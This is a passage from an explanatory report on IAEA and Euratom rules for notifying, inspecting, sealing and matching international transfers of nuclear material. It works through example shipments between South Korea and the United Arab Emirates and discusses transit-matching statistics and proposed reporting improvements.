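The longer period covers shipments that a company spaces more than three months apart. If a plant sends 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5% to the same country in January, May and September, the total is about 1.2 effective kilograms. The regulation requires notice of these shipments, while INFCIRC/153 does not. But if three plants each send 200 kilograms of this uranium to the same country within a month, Article 23 does not require them to notify the Commission, so it would have to find out in some other way that their combined shipments exceed the IAEA's threshold.

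The deadlines are also tight. Without public holidays, eight working days are 10 or 12 calendar days, less than the two weeks in paragraph 92. Five working days are seven calendar days, so an importer that waits until the last day leaves the Commission no time to forward the notice under the model deadline. Paragraphs 92 and 95 allow different procedures by agreement, and Euratom's arrangements with the IAEA may provide for them. Article 38 still requires companies and the Commission to apply these rules in conformity with the safeguards agreements, so a cautious company would send its notice earlier than the regulation requires.

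Some countries that supply nuclear material to the European Union keep a right of consent over its later export. If a transfer needs this consent, the regulation requires more than notification. The transfer may not take place until the Commission has confirmed that the supplier country has consented.

#### Transfers inside the European Union

Whether a shipment within the European Union needs advance notice depends on whether it crosses the line between France, the only nuclear-weapon State in the Union, and the other members:

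| Route | Advance notice to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Germany to Sweden | No |
| Germany to France | Yes, from both companies |
| France to Germany | Yes, from both companies |
| Germany to the United Kingdom | Yes, from the German company |
| Canada to the Netherlands | Yes, from the Dutch company |

France has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The other 26 EU members and Euratom are all parties to a single agreement, in force since 21 February 1977. This is probably why the regulation treats a shipment from Germany to Sweden much like a movement between two plants in the same country. The material still moves from one material balance area to another, so both companies record it in their accounts. But the IAEA does not get the advance notice it would get if Germany and Sweden had separate agreements.

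A procedure modeled on the nuclear one could include the same exception, letting a group of countries drop advance notice among themselves if they share one accounting authority that sees both sides of each transfer.

### A shipment of 60 assemblies

Suppose that a plant in South Korea sells the 60-assembly reload described earlier to a power station in the United Arab Emirates, that both States use the model deadlines, and that responsibility passes when the ship docks in the Emirates. The timetable in 2027 could look like this:

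| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The companies sign the contract. South Korea can notify the IAEA from now on. |
| 19 April | Last day for South Korea's notice to reach the IAEA |
| 3 May | The plant begins packing. |
| 12 May | The ship leaves South Korea. |
| 9 June | The ship docks, and the Emirates assume responsibility. Last day for the Emirates to send their notice |
| 21 June | The power station begins unpacking. |
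| 30 June | Last day for South Korea's inventory change report for May |
| 30 July | Last day for the Emirates' inventory change report for June |

South Korea's notice would describe 60 fuel assemblies containing 27,600 kilograms of uranium, of which 1,242 kilograms are uranium-235. It would give the chemical composition as uranium dioxide and the physical form as pellets inside finished assemblies. It might also list 30 containers, each holding two assemblies, with lids that an inspector could seal. The remaining entries would give the plant's material balance area, the Emirates as the destination, the sea route, and the expected dates of packing, departure, arrival and the change of responsibility.

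The Emirates' notice would repeat the description of the fuel, name South Korea as the shipping State, and give the place and date of unpacking (the power station, 21 June). The Emirates must send it by 9 June, when they assume responsibility for the fuel, although the seven-day deadline alone would allow it to arrive as late as 14 June.

If the States had agreed that responsibility would pass when the ship left South Korea, the Emirates would have to send their notice by 12 May, 40 days before unpacking. If the power station instead planned to unpack on 11 June, two days after the ship docked, the seven-day deadline would come first, and the notice would have to arrive by 4 June.

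Without the notices, the IAEA might first learn of the shipment from South Korea's inventory change report, which could arrive as late as 30 June, nine days after unpacking begins.

If the plant were in Sweden instead, a notice that reached the Commission on 21 April would meet Euratom's deadline of 8 working days. Under the model text, however, the IAEA should have the notice by 19 April, two days earlier.

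### When a shipment is postponed or cancelled

Shipping dates often change after the State has sent its notice. If packing, dispatch, the change of responsibility or unpacking is delayed, Code 3.6.5 requires the State to report the delay as soon as possible and give the new dates if it knows them.

Suppose a crane at the South Korean plant breaks down on 29 April, and the plant moves packing from 3 May to 17 May. South Korea should inform the IAEA on 29 April, because an inspector may already have booked a flight. The model text does not require a new form or a new two-week period. If the ship now leaves on 26 May and docks on 23 June, the dates in the import notice will change too. If the Emirates have already sent that notice, they have to report the new dates for the change of responsibility and for unpacking. Otherwise they can put the new dates in the notice when they send it.

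Code 3.6.5 does not cover shipments moved to an earlier date. If the plant wants to pack on 26 April instead of 3 May, a notice that arrived on 19 April leaves the IAEA only one week. The sensible course is to give the full two weeks' notice unless doing so would delay the shipment, and to tell the IAEA about the change immediately in either case. The Euratom regulation is clearer, since Article 26 requires companies to report without delay any change in the dates of packing, transport or unpacking.

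The State must instead send a special report (paragraph 97) if an unusual incident or circumstances, including a significant delay during the journey, lead it to believe that it has or may have lost nuclear material. The model text requires the State to send this report immediately but does not define "significant". If a ship waits three days for a berth, the State would normally need to send only a message with the new date. If the carrier has lost contact with the ship, the State should send a special report.

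Neither INFCIRC/153 nor Code 3.6 contains a rule for cancelled shipments. The closest rule covers delays, and a State should probably treat a cancellation as a delay without a new date. As soon as the companies cancel, the exporting State should tell the IAEA and withdraw its notice in writing. The importing State should do the same if it has already sent its own notice. Otherwise the IAEA may send an inspector unnecessarily, or later look for a shipment that never left. If an inspector has already sealed the containers, the State should also consult the IAEA before the plant opens them.

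If the plant's new buyer is a power station in the same country as the original buyer, the exporting State could correct the place of destination and any dates that have changed. If the new buyer is in another country, the State should send a new notice at least two weeks before packing, because the destination State and probably the point of transfer have changed. If the fuel is already packed, the State should contact the IAEA at once and ask whether it wants the plant to reopen any containers.

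## What the IAEA may do with a notice, and who is responsible in transit

A notice lets the IAEA send inspectors before the material leaves or when the recipient unpacks it, but gives the IAEA no power to delay the shipment. Under paragraph 93 of the IAEA text, an export notice should enable the IAEA to identify the material "if necessary" and, if possible, verify its quantity and composition before it leaves the country. The IAEA may also seal the packed material if it wishes or if the exporting State asks. Import notices have the same purpose under paragraph 96, but inspectors do these checks when the material is unpacked, and the paragraph doesn't mention seals.

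The words "if necessary" mean the IAEA can let a shipment go without inspecting it. Under Code 4.2.2 of the IAEA's model Subsidiary Arrangements, the IAEA tells the State immediately after receiving the notice whether it intends to inspect. This helps the plant plan its work, but it also tells the State which shipments the IAEA does not intend to check. In the example of the 60 assemblies, South Korea could know this two weeks before packing. The model text does not say the answer is final, and the agreement requires only 24 hours' warning of an inspection, so the IAEA can presumably still change its mind.

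### The right to inspect a transfer

The inspection of a transfer is a type of ad hoc inspection (paragraph 71(c)). The IAEA also makes ad hoc inspections to check a State's initial report of its nuclear material, before the State and the IAEA have agreed detailed arrangements for each facility. The rules for transfers differ from those for other inspections:

| Inspection | Minimum warning | Where inspectors may go |
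|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, for a transfer | 24 hours | The places of packing or delivery named in the notice |
| Ad hoc, for the initial report | One week | Any place where that report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material |
| Routine | 24 hours for most plants and stores with plutonium or uranium above 5%; one week elsewhere, including reactors | Agreed strategic points in each facility, and the accounting records |
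| Special | As soon as possible after consulting the State | Places agreed with the State |

The fuel plant in South Korea handles uranium enriched to less than 5%, so it would normally get a week's warning of a routine inspection. But if it plans to pack fuel for export on 3 May, the IAEA can announce an inspection as late as 2 May.

Under paragraph 76(b), the State's notice of a transfer determines where inspectors may go. If South Korea names a warehouse outside the plant as the place of packing, inspectors may visit the warehouse even if it contains no strategic point for routine inspections. But paragraph 76(b) does not let them open a container at a port or on a ship. If a shipment is below the threshold and the State has not announced it voluntarily, there is no notified place to visit, and the IAEA would have to rely on its routine inspections.

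The limits on inspection effort in paragraph 80 apply only to routine inspections, so as worded, a visit to check an export does not count toward them. But the IAEA's criteria for how intensively to inspect a facility include how much material the State exchanges with other States and what the IAEA has already verified in connection with that trade (paragraph 81(d)).

When the IAEA gives a State 24 hours' warning of an inspection, paragraph 83 requires it to name the inspectors, and the State must already have accepted them. A State has 30 days to answer when the IAEA proposes a new inspector (paragraph 85), so the IAEA needs to get inspectors accepted before notice of a transfer arrives. If a State's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board (paragraph 9). The State may send its own officials with the inspectors, as long as the officials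 do not delay them.

### What inspectors check

An inspector may be able to identify a fuel assembly just by comparing its serial number with the plant's records, but verifying its composition requires a measurement. Paragraphs 74 and 75 allow inspectors to make their own measurements, check the calibration of the plant's instruments, watch staff take samples, and obtain duplicates of those samples. For a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, an inspector might check the scale, watch staff weigh the cylinder, and arrange to send a duplicate sample to a laboratory.

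The shipment does not have to wait for the laboratory's result, so the cylinder may leave before the analysis is finished. If the measured enrichment then differs from the declared figure, the IAEA has to raise the discrepancy with the exporting State or check the cylinder again at its destination.

Inspectors may not operate the plant themselves or give orders to its staff (paragraph 87). If they want a container opened or an assembly lifted out of storage, they have to ask the operator. In IAEA member States, the agency pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request (paragraph 15(a)). It reimburses other extraordinary expenses only if it has agreed to do so in advance, so a plant that has to reopen a packed container needs that agreement first to recover the cost.

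### How a seal connects the two inspections

A seal is a device that shows whether someone has opened a container. Each seal has its own identifier, such as a number, so that an inspector can tell it from a replacement. A seal does not have to be strong enough to keep the container closed, because its purpose is only to reveal an opening.

Suppose an inspector in South Korea measures two fuel assemblies, watches workers load them into a container, seals the lid and records the seal's number. Seven weeks later, another inspector finds the same seal intact at the power station in the Emirates. The second inspector can conclude, without measuring again, that the container still holds the same two assemblies. If the seal is broken or has a different number, the inspector needs to measure the fuel.

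If an inspector arrives after packing and seals the closed container, the seal will show only that nobody has opened it since. Without an earlier check of the contents, the seal can't show that the container held two assemblies. The inspector also has to examine the container itself, because someone could cut through the side and leave the seal on the lid intact.

One IAEA inspector passes the information to another, and the two governments do not exchange it through the IAEA. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA may not give other States information it obtains while applying safeguards, so it can't simply send the South Korean measurements to the Emirates. The buyer has to rely on the seller's figures and its own measurements. The same paragraph protects the notices, which would help a thief because they show when and where nuclear material will be moving.

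An exporting State may itself want to request a seal, because if the recipient later reports an assembly missing, an intact seal is good evidence that the assembly did not disappear during the voyage.

It is less clear whether the IAEA can insist on a seal. Paragraph 93 refers to sealing "if the Agency so wishes", which sounds like a right. But paragraph 75(e) allows the IAEA to apply seals "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements". The two paragraphs are easiest to reconcile if the State and the IAEA agree on the use of seals in advance, and the IAEA then decides which shipments to seal. If their arrangements don't mention seals, a reluctant State could cite paragraph 75(e) to refuse one.

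Someone also has to examine the seals at the destination. The IAEA is not allowed to delay unpacking, so if its inspector is late, the power station's staff can break the seals and open the containers. The IAEA and the State could arrange for the staff to photograph and keep the seals, but this would be weaker evidence than an inspector's examination.

### Notice is not a request for consent

The clearest evidence is paragraph 93, under which no action the IAEA has "taken or contemplated" in response to the notice may delay the transfer. The word "contemplated" covers an inspection the IAEA has announced but not yet begun. If the inspector's flight to South Korea is cancelled on 2 May, the plant can still pack the fuel on 3 May. Paragraph 96 has a similar rule for unpacking.

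The paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 on international transfers do not require the IAEA's agreement, although other paragraphs explicitly require it for other activities. A State that wants to use safeguarded material to make alloys or ceramics must agree with the IAEA on the conditions for ending safeguards (paragraph 13), and the arrangement for submarine fuel also needs the IAEA's agreement (paragraph 14). For transfers, the IAEA's reply under Code 4.2.2 concerns only whether it will inspect. Paragraph 4(a) also requires the IAEA to avoid hampering the international exchange of nuclear material.

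#### Why States wanted this limit

The commercial argument is that even a short delay can be expensive. A power station orders fuel for a planned shutdown, and if a late inspector makes the fuel supplier miss a sailing, the supplier may have to wait weeks for another suitable ship. If the reactor then stands idle, the two companies bear the loss, although neither caused the delay. Such delays would have added to the fears about competitiveness that Ungerer reported from the negotiations.

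Sovereignty is another argument against requiring the IAEA to approve exports. Governments license their own nuclear exports and answer for those decisions. If the IAEA also had to approve each export, governments would need permission from an organisation whose Board includes their competitors. Approval might also make the IAEA partly responsible for a sale that later went wrong. Under the present rule, the IAEA can verify a shipment without judging whether it should take place.

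#### What the limit costs

The drawback is that a shipment can leave unchecked. How much this matters depends on what happens to the material next. If inspectors miss the 60 assemblies in South Korea, they can count them when the power station unpacks them, or later in storage. Uranium hexafluoride is harder to check later, because it loses its separate identity once an enrichment plant mixes it with other uranium. If the material goes to a nuclear-weapon State, the IAEA may have no later opportunity to check it. According to the IAEA's glossary, the agency applies safeguards in those States only at facilities it selects from a list the government offers.

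The limit can also help a State that gives notice late. If South Korea's notice arrives on 1 May instead of 19 April, the IAEA has two days to find an accepted inspector, give 24 hours' warning and get the inspector to the plant. It can ask the plant to wait but cannot require it to. It can complain about the late notice afterwards, but by then the containers will be closed.

An inspector may also find a problem before the ship leaves, such as only 59 assemblies in storage when the plant's records list 60. The inspector has no power to stop the 59 from leaving, but the IAEA can demand an explanation and seek a special inspection. If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material to weapons, it can also call on the State to take that action without delay (paragraph 18).

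INFCIRC/153 does not say whether the Board could use paragraph 18 to have a shipment held. The text probably allows it, because paragraph 93 rules out only delays that result from the notice, and the Board would be responding to the missing assembly. The State would still have to carry out the request. If it refused, and the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, the Board could make a report under the IAEA's Statute (paragraph 19). The ship would probably be loaded before these steps were complete.

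### Who is responsible during the journey

Under paragraph 91, either the exporting or the importing State is responsible for nuclear material throughout its journey. The exporting State remains responsible until the importing State takes over, at a point the two States agree on. If they have not agreed on an earlier point, responsibility passes when the material reaches its destination.

This responsibility is "for purposes of the Agreement", meaning for safeguards. It does not determine who owns the fuel, who guards it or who pays if the ship sinks. The buyer might own the fuel once it leaves the factory, while South Korea remains responsible for it under safeguards until it reaches the Emirates.

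A State does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its land, airspace or territorial waters, or travels on a ship under its flag or in one of its aircraft. If the South Korean fuel travels on a ship registered in Panama and stops in Singapore, neither Panama nor Singapore becomes responsible for it. The IAEA's guidance confirms that States along the route have no duty to report the transfer.

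This keeps the accounts simple. Otherwise, fuel might pass through the accounts of four countries in a month, including two that never opened the containers. The disadvantage is that only the sending and receiving countries report to the IAEA. If someone removed a container in Singapore during transit, paragraph 91 would not require Singapore to tell the IAEA that the container had arrived or failed to leave.

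The word "merely" limits the exception. If a company in Singapore bought the fuel or took it into a nuclear facility for processing, the material would no longer be merely passing through, and Singapore should treat it as an import. A long stay in a port warehouse is harder to classify because INFCIRC/153 sets no maximum transit time. It would be sensible for the exporting State to report the delay and for the States involved to consult the IAEA.

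### How safeguards pass from one agreement to another

Paragraph 12 ends safeguards under the exporting State's agreement when responsibility for the material passes to the importing State. In the example, South Korea's agreement with the IAEA covers the fuel until the ship docks on 9 June, and the Emirates' agreement covers it from then on. The IAEA must record each transfer and, where applicable, the renewed application of safeguards.

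When a State exports material, the IAEA must end safeguards under that State's agreement once the recipient has assumed responsibility, even if no inspector has seen the material arrive. By contrast, if a State wants to end safeguards because material has been used up or diluted, the IAEA must first determine that this is true (paragraph 11).

The handover of responsibility does not have to coincide with any movement of the fuel. The assemblies leave the South Korean plant, and therefore its accounts, on 12 May, but South Korea remains responsible for them for another four weeks. If the two States had agreed that responsibility would pass when the fuel left South Korea, the Emirates would be responsible for it while it was still thousands of kilometres away. If the ship then sank, the loss would fall under the Emirates' agreement even though the fuel had never reached the country.

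The words "where applicable" are necessary because safeguards do not always resume. If Canada exports uranium to the United States, safeguards under the Canadian agreement end when the United States takes responsibility for it. The uranium comes under IAEA safeguards again only if it goes to a facility where the IAEA applies them.

### Reporting a loss or a serious delay

Thieves often steal radioactive material while it is being moved. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), an IAEA database contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts from 1993 to 2025, based on voluntary reports from States. Almost 55% of them, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. In more than 59% of those cases, nobody has recovered the material. (The article gives about 400 as the number of unrecovered cases, but its percentages imply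 roughly 240.)

These figures cover all radioactive material, and most of the stolen or missing items were radioactive sources used in industry or medicine. Thieves may take these to sell the equipment or its scrap metal. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often anyone steals reactor fuel or plutonium, but they show why the rules treat an unexplained delay as a possible loss.

Paragraph 97 requires a State to make a special report if it suspects a loss in transit, whatever the quantity. A single spare assembly of 0.93 effective kilograms needs no advance notice, but the State must report its loss in transit. The general rule in paragraph 68 requires a report of a suspected loss only if it exceeds limits set in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Paragraph 68 also requires a report if containment has unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed material without authorisation.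 A broken seal could require a report if the arrangements specify a sealed container.

The deadlines differ too. The model Subsidiary Arrangements allow 72 hours from the event for a report under paragraph 68, but require a report under paragraph 97 immediately after the incident becomes known. The IAEA's guidance combines the two by asking for every special report immediately, and no later than 72 hours after the event. That deadline can be impossible to meet during a voyage. If someone steals a container on 20 May and the crew discovers the theft only when the ship docks on 9 June, the deadline passed on 23 May. The model text for paragraph 97 is more practical because its deadline starts when the State learns of the loss.

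Under the guidance, whichever State believes there may have been a loss has a duty to report it. The Emirates should therefore report if the buyer learns that a container is missing, even if South Korea is still responsible for the fuel. If both States know, both should report, because each might otherwise assume that the other had done so.

The IAEA can follow up a special report with a special inspection (paragraph 73(a)). It must first consult the State, and it needs the State's agreement to visit places outside its normal access (paragraph 77). If they disagree, the matter can go to the Board or to arbitration, unless it is urgent enough for paragraph 18 to apply. The IAEA says it has not made special inspections often. They may also help little with a loss in transit. South Korea can open its own plants and ports to inspectors but not a port in Singapore, so if the container disappeared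 there, the IAEA would have to approach Singapore separately.

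## How receipt is confirmed and the two States' reports are matched

If a shipment disappears and nobody makes a special report, the first sign may be that the IAEA receives no record of its arrival. This record is normally an entry in the receiving State's inventory change report, which the IAEA compares with the exporting State's entry for the same material. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards at its destination, the exporting State must arrange for the receiving State to send a confirmation within three months (paragraph 94).

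### When the material stays under safeguards

When the 60 fuel assemblies reach the power station in the Emirates, the station records an import in its accounts. The Emirates include the import in their inventory change report for June, which is due by 30 July. Nobody has to send the IAEA a separate message confirming that the assemblies arrived.

The recipient may have up to 60 days after an arrival to report it to the IAEA, and much longer if it has a small quantities protocol and reports only once a year.

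If the fuel sank on the way, the Emirates would have no import to report. Their report for June would also leave out the fuel if it were late or standing unrecorded in the power station. The IAEA could notice the omission only by comparing the report with what it already knew about the shipment. South Korea's inventory change report shows that the fuel left, but not when it should arrive. The advance notices give the expected dates of arrival and unpacking, so the IAEA could call the Emirates in late June instead of waiting until the end of July.

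### When the material leaves safeguards

Paragraph 94 of the IAEA text covers exports to a State where the material will not be under IAEA safeguards, which usually means a nuclear-weapon State. The exporting State's safeguards agreement can't impose duties on the recipient, just as South Korea's can't bind the United States. The exporting State therefore has to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. It could, for example, make confirmation a condition of its agreement with the recipient's government.

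Suppose the same ship had taken the 60 assemblies to an American power station where the IAEA does not apply safeguards, and that the United States took responsibility when the ship docked. The deadlines would compare as follows:

| | Emirates | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Form of confirmation | Entry in the inventory change report | Confirmation that South Korea has arranged |
| Deadline | 30 July | 9 September |
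| Days after the ship leaves (12 May) | 79 | 120 |
| Days after the ship docks (9 June) | 51 | 92 |

The two States can change the deadline for the United States to confirm the transfer by choosing a different point at which responsibility passes. If the United States took responsibility when the ship left South Korea, its confirmation would be due by 12 August. But it could then confirm the transfer while the ship was still at sea, so the confirmation would not show that the fuel had arrived. If responsibility passed on arrival and the ship sank on the way, the three-month period for confirmation would never begin. The IAEA would have to rely on South Korea's special report, or on noticing that the expected date had passed.

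The confirmation is also weaker evidence than an inventory change report from a country under full safeguards, because inspectors normally can't check it by counting the assemblies.

The nuclear-weapon States also report imports and exports voluntarily. France joined the three original participants in 1984 and China followed in 1991, according to the IAEA. Nardi, who headed the agency's section for safeguards data processing, wrote in a 1986 IAEA Bulletin article, *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, that these States decided to report because they sent or received most of the nuclear material traded internationally.

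Exporting countries have their own reasons to want receipt confirmed. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, under agreements that forbid military use. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) explains that the IAEA's comparison of American shipments with foreign receipts is central to confirming that the material arrived.

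### How transit matching works

The IAEA applies transit matching to transfers between two material balance areas in the same country as well as to exports.

States' inventory change reports and the voluntary reports go into a database in Vienna. Nardi explained that after checking that the reports are valid, the IAEA's software lists every record of an international shipment and searches for a receipt reported by the destination country. If it finds one that meets its criteria, it marks the shipment as matched. The criteria are strict, so wrong matches are unlikely. In particular, the shipper and the receiver must report the same batch name. According to the IAEA's guide to reporting practice, automatic matching is easier when the amounts agree too.

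Analysts then search for the remaining receipts by hand. An analyst might find one with a different batch name but about the right weight, dated a few weeks after the shipment. This can take a long time because there may be many other records to look through. Since January 1989, analysts have had help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules of judgement. *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* (Costantini, 1990) reported that the expert system had completely replaced the earlier manual system for international transfers.

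If the analysts find no match, the IAEA asks the States to explain. Every three months, if there are gaps to raise, it sends the receiving State an Import Communication listing shipments that other States reported sending to it. Every six months, it sends the exporting State a Semi-Annual Statement listing that State's shipments that remain unconfirmed. The IAEA also asks about receipts for which no State has reported a shipment.

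An Import Communication gives one State information that another has reported, despite the confidentiality rule in paragraph 5. But it goes to the State named as the destination, which should already know about the shipment.

In an example from the IAEA's guide, a State authority responds by searching the national database and the inventory change reports, and by speaking to the plant's accounting staff and the IAEA. It then explains as many of the gaps as it can and attaches copies of the relevant records. If the other State has failed to report its side, the IAEA has to pursue the matter with that State.

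The IAEA would like an answer before its next Statement. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) argues that States should not leave unmatched transfers open for months, years or even decades, because they become harder to resolve with time.

The agency will probably also write to a State that announced an export but never reported that it took place, for example because the companies cancelled it.

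#### How long a gap can last before a State receives a letter

If a receipt becomes overdue just after an Import Communication has gone out, the next Import Communication may be three months away. The receiving State might therefore get its first written question five months after the material should have arrived, counting 60 days for the inventory change report and three months for the letter. The exporting State might have to wait eight months for its Semi-Annual Statement.

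For material that leaves safeguards, the exporting State might wait up to nine months after the recipient takes responsibility, if the IAEA asks about a missing confirmation in the same Statement. This maximum applies to routine letters and assumes that the analysts finish their search in time. The IAEA can ask sooner about an important shipment.

### Gaps too small to raise

The IAEA leaves small transactions out of its Statements so that States can concentrate on larger ones. It explained the limits in a letter of 15 February 1985, and its 2016 guide lists them as follows:

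| Material | Largest transaction left out | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 16 g | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 50 g of fissile isotopes | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 150 g of fissile isotopes | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 20 kg | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 30 kg | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 40 kg | 20 tonnes |

Every limit except the one for depleted uranium is one five-hundredth of a significant quantity. The same ratio would allow 40 kilograms of depleted uranium instead of 30. The IAEA was reviewing the 30-kilogram limit in 2016.

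The limits are far below the threshold for advance notification. The single fuel assembly of 0.93 effective kilograms needs no advance notice, but it contains 20.7 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 138 times the limit for low-enriched uranium, so the IAEA would still ask about a missing receipt.

Because the limits apply to each transaction, a State could in theory send 500 shipments of 16 grams of plutonium, which together make up a significant quantity, without any of them appearing in a Statement. But the IAEA would still have both States' inventory change reports and could notice the pattern.

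### An example: two batches merged on receipt

Suppose two plants in Japan each send uranium dioxide powder, enriched to 4%, to a fuel plant in South Korea. One ships 600 kilograms of uranium as batch A-17, and the other ships 400 kilograms as batch B-04. The South Korean plant empties both into one large container, weighs the contents and reports a single receipt of 998.5 kilograms as batch K-88.

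The software finds no receipt for A-17 or B-04, and no shipment called K-88. The IAEA now has two unmatched shipments and one unmatched receipt, although all the powder has arrived.

An analyst who compares the three records may see that the shipments add up to 1,000 kilograms and that the enrichment and dates fit. The missing 1.5 kilograms could be a difference between scales. But the analyst has to guess which batches the plant combined, and in a busy month several combinations might produce a similar total. If the analyst can't settle the question, both shipments will appear in South Korea's next Import Communication. The plant can answer with its receiving records, which should show what went into the container.

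The plant could have avoided the problem by making its entries in a different order:

1. It reports the receipt of A-17 at 600 kilograms and B-04 at 400 kilograms, using the shippers' names and weights.
2. It weighs the batches separately, finds 599.1 and 399.4 kilograms, and enters shipper/receiver differences of 0.9 and 0.6 kilograms.
3. It combines the powder and records the new batch, K-88, at 998.5 kilograms.

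If the plant weighed the batches before combining them, its accounts would show the same final stock, but the software could match both shipments immediately. The plant would also know which shipment was short. Paragraph 32(c) requires procedures for reviewing such differences, and a review is harder if the plant knows only the combined weight.

If the plant had received only 960 kilograms, a naming problem would not explain the 40-kilogram shortfall. Weighing error is unlikely to explain it either, because scales of this kind are normally much more accurate. The IAEA would need to find out whether part of a batch had stayed in Japan or gone missing on the way.

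### How many transfers the software matches

The best published figures on international matching come from Nardi's article, which gives the position at the end of May 1986:

| Year | Shipment records | Matched by software | Matched by hand | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
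| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |
| 1986 (to May) | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 1,870 |

The software matched about 15% of the records for 1982 and 26% of those for 1985. With the analysts' help, the IAEA eventually matched almost 99% of all records for 1982 to 1984. The figures for 1985 and 1986 look worse mainly because many receiving States had not yet reported, as some of the material was still in transit and some reports were not yet due.

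These figures count records, and one shipment usually requires several. If a plant treats each assembly as a batch, a reload of 60 assemblies sent on one ship produces 60 shipment records, and a badly chosen naming system could leave all of them unmatched.

The unmatched records up to September 1985 also concerned amounts far below a significant quantity, according to Nardi. A record is unmatched when the IAEA has not yet found the other State's report of the transfer, usually because of a mistake or delay in reporting, so an unmatched record is not evidence of diversion.

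A match shows that two States have given consistent accounts of a transfer, but not that the accounts are true. If neither State reports a transfer, the IAEA has nothing to match.

#### The Oak Ridge studies

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, returned to the subject in 2013. Its researchers worked with the NRC, the American nuclear material tracking system and the IAEA section that analyses States' declarations. They examined how the IAEA matched transfers and how much effort and time this took. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) presented the recommendations, including common reporting practices among nuclear-weapon States.

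A two-day meeting at Oak Ridge followed in February 2016. Ten invited representatives from the United States, Canada, Japan, Euratom and the IAEA described their reporting methods, and then two groups each worked through four cases about a fictional State called Neptune. In one case, Neptune had reported an export but learned two weeks later that the ship had broken down and returned with the material still on board. No foreign receipt could match that export, so Neptune would have to correct its accounts.

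The 2016 report by Gilligan and colleagues gives these figures:

| Measure | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Transactions reported to the IAEA each year | 900,000 |
| Domestic and foreign transfers among them | 500,000 |
| Domestic transfers matched by software | 95% |
| Foreign transfers matched by software | 25% |

The report doesn't give the number of foreign transfers among the 500,000. If a tenth were foreign, analysts would have had to handle about 37,500 foreign transfers and 22,500 domestic ones. It also doesn't give the number of transfers that remained unmatched after the analysts finished, so the 25% can't be read as the share that the IAEA confirmed.

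The figure for foreign transfers is close to Nardi's for 1985. The counts may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that automatic matching of international shipments improved little in thirty years.

The 2016 figures are ten years old. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) still used the same percentages in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, taken from a 2017 study by their own laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The IAEA may have improved its software or received better reports since then.

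### Why foreign transfers are harder to match

Records of domestic transfers are easier to match because both plants report to the same State authority, which can require them to use the same codes and can correct a mismatch before it sends the records to the IAEA. For an export, two authorities work separately, often with different software.

The receiving plant may not know the shipper's batch name, or may use one that fits its own system. Nardi identified this as an important reason the software failed. Merged batches add to the problem, as do plants that report their own measured weights instead of the shipper's figures.

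Errors in country and facility codes can make a matching report much harder to find. In Nardi's example, country A sends material to country B but enters the code for country X by mistake. Country B correctly reports a receipt from country A, but under a different batch name. The software searches country X's reports, and the shipment will probably remain unmatched until somebody finds the error. In another of the Neptune cases, a domestic facility had reported an export under the code of a foreign plant that had already closed.

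Two States may also disagree about whether material has reached the 34(c) stage. If the exporting State considers a mine's uranium concentrate less refined than that, it will not include the export in an inventory change report. If the importing State then reports the same concentrate as natural uranium under full safeguards, the IAEA has a receipt but no corresponding shipment.

Voluntary reporting causes further gaps. One nuclear-weapon State may report a shipment that another does not report receiving, and neither has broken a rule. Their reports may also leave out details that an inventory change report must contain, so the analysts have less information to search with. Gilligan and colleagues attributed some unmatched imports and exports to these differences.

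Late reports cause many temporary gaps, but the participants at Oak Ridge concluded that inaccurate reports caused more delay. They based this on experience, since the study does not break down the unmatched records by cause.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is for the recipient to report the shipper's batch name and weights first and make any corrections afterwards, which requires the shipper to send this information in time. A consultants' meeting in 1981 had already stressed that States need to agree on how to identify batches, and the Oak Ridge participants were still asking for better use of batch names in 2016.

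Container numbers could help match reports when batch names differ. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, proposed linking batch names to numbers such as those on uranium hexafluoride cylinders. If a plant gave a cylinder's contents a new batch name, software could still recognise the cylinder. At the time, States did not have to report these numbers. Reusable cylinders would also need care, because the same number could appear in several shipments.

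The Oak Ridge participants had further suggestions for State authorities:

- train the people who prepare reports at least once a year;
- use electronic reporting, with automatic checks that catch errors before a report leaves the country;
- set up a permanent email address for matching questions, so that they don't go to someone who has changed jobs;
- arrange for major trading partners to exchange advance notices and confirm receipts directly.

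The direct exchange would add a check that doesn't depend on the IAEA's letters. South Korea would expect a message from the Emirates when the fuel arrived, and if none came, it could start asking questions within days.

The participants also wanted the IAEA to explain in its letters why a record had failed to match, and to provide a secure website where States could resolve questions with each other. They suggested publishing the number of unmatched transfers for each country in the agency's annual safeguards report. This might persuade governments to give the work more attention, but the IAEA would first have to decide what to count, because otherwise a State could look careless when its trading partner had reported late.

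For the nuclear-weapon States, Gilligan and colleagues recommended clearer reporting guidelines, a review of the thresholds and a single point of contact in each country. These States report voluntarily, however, so stricter requirements might make them less willing to do so.

#### Scored matches and shared ledgers

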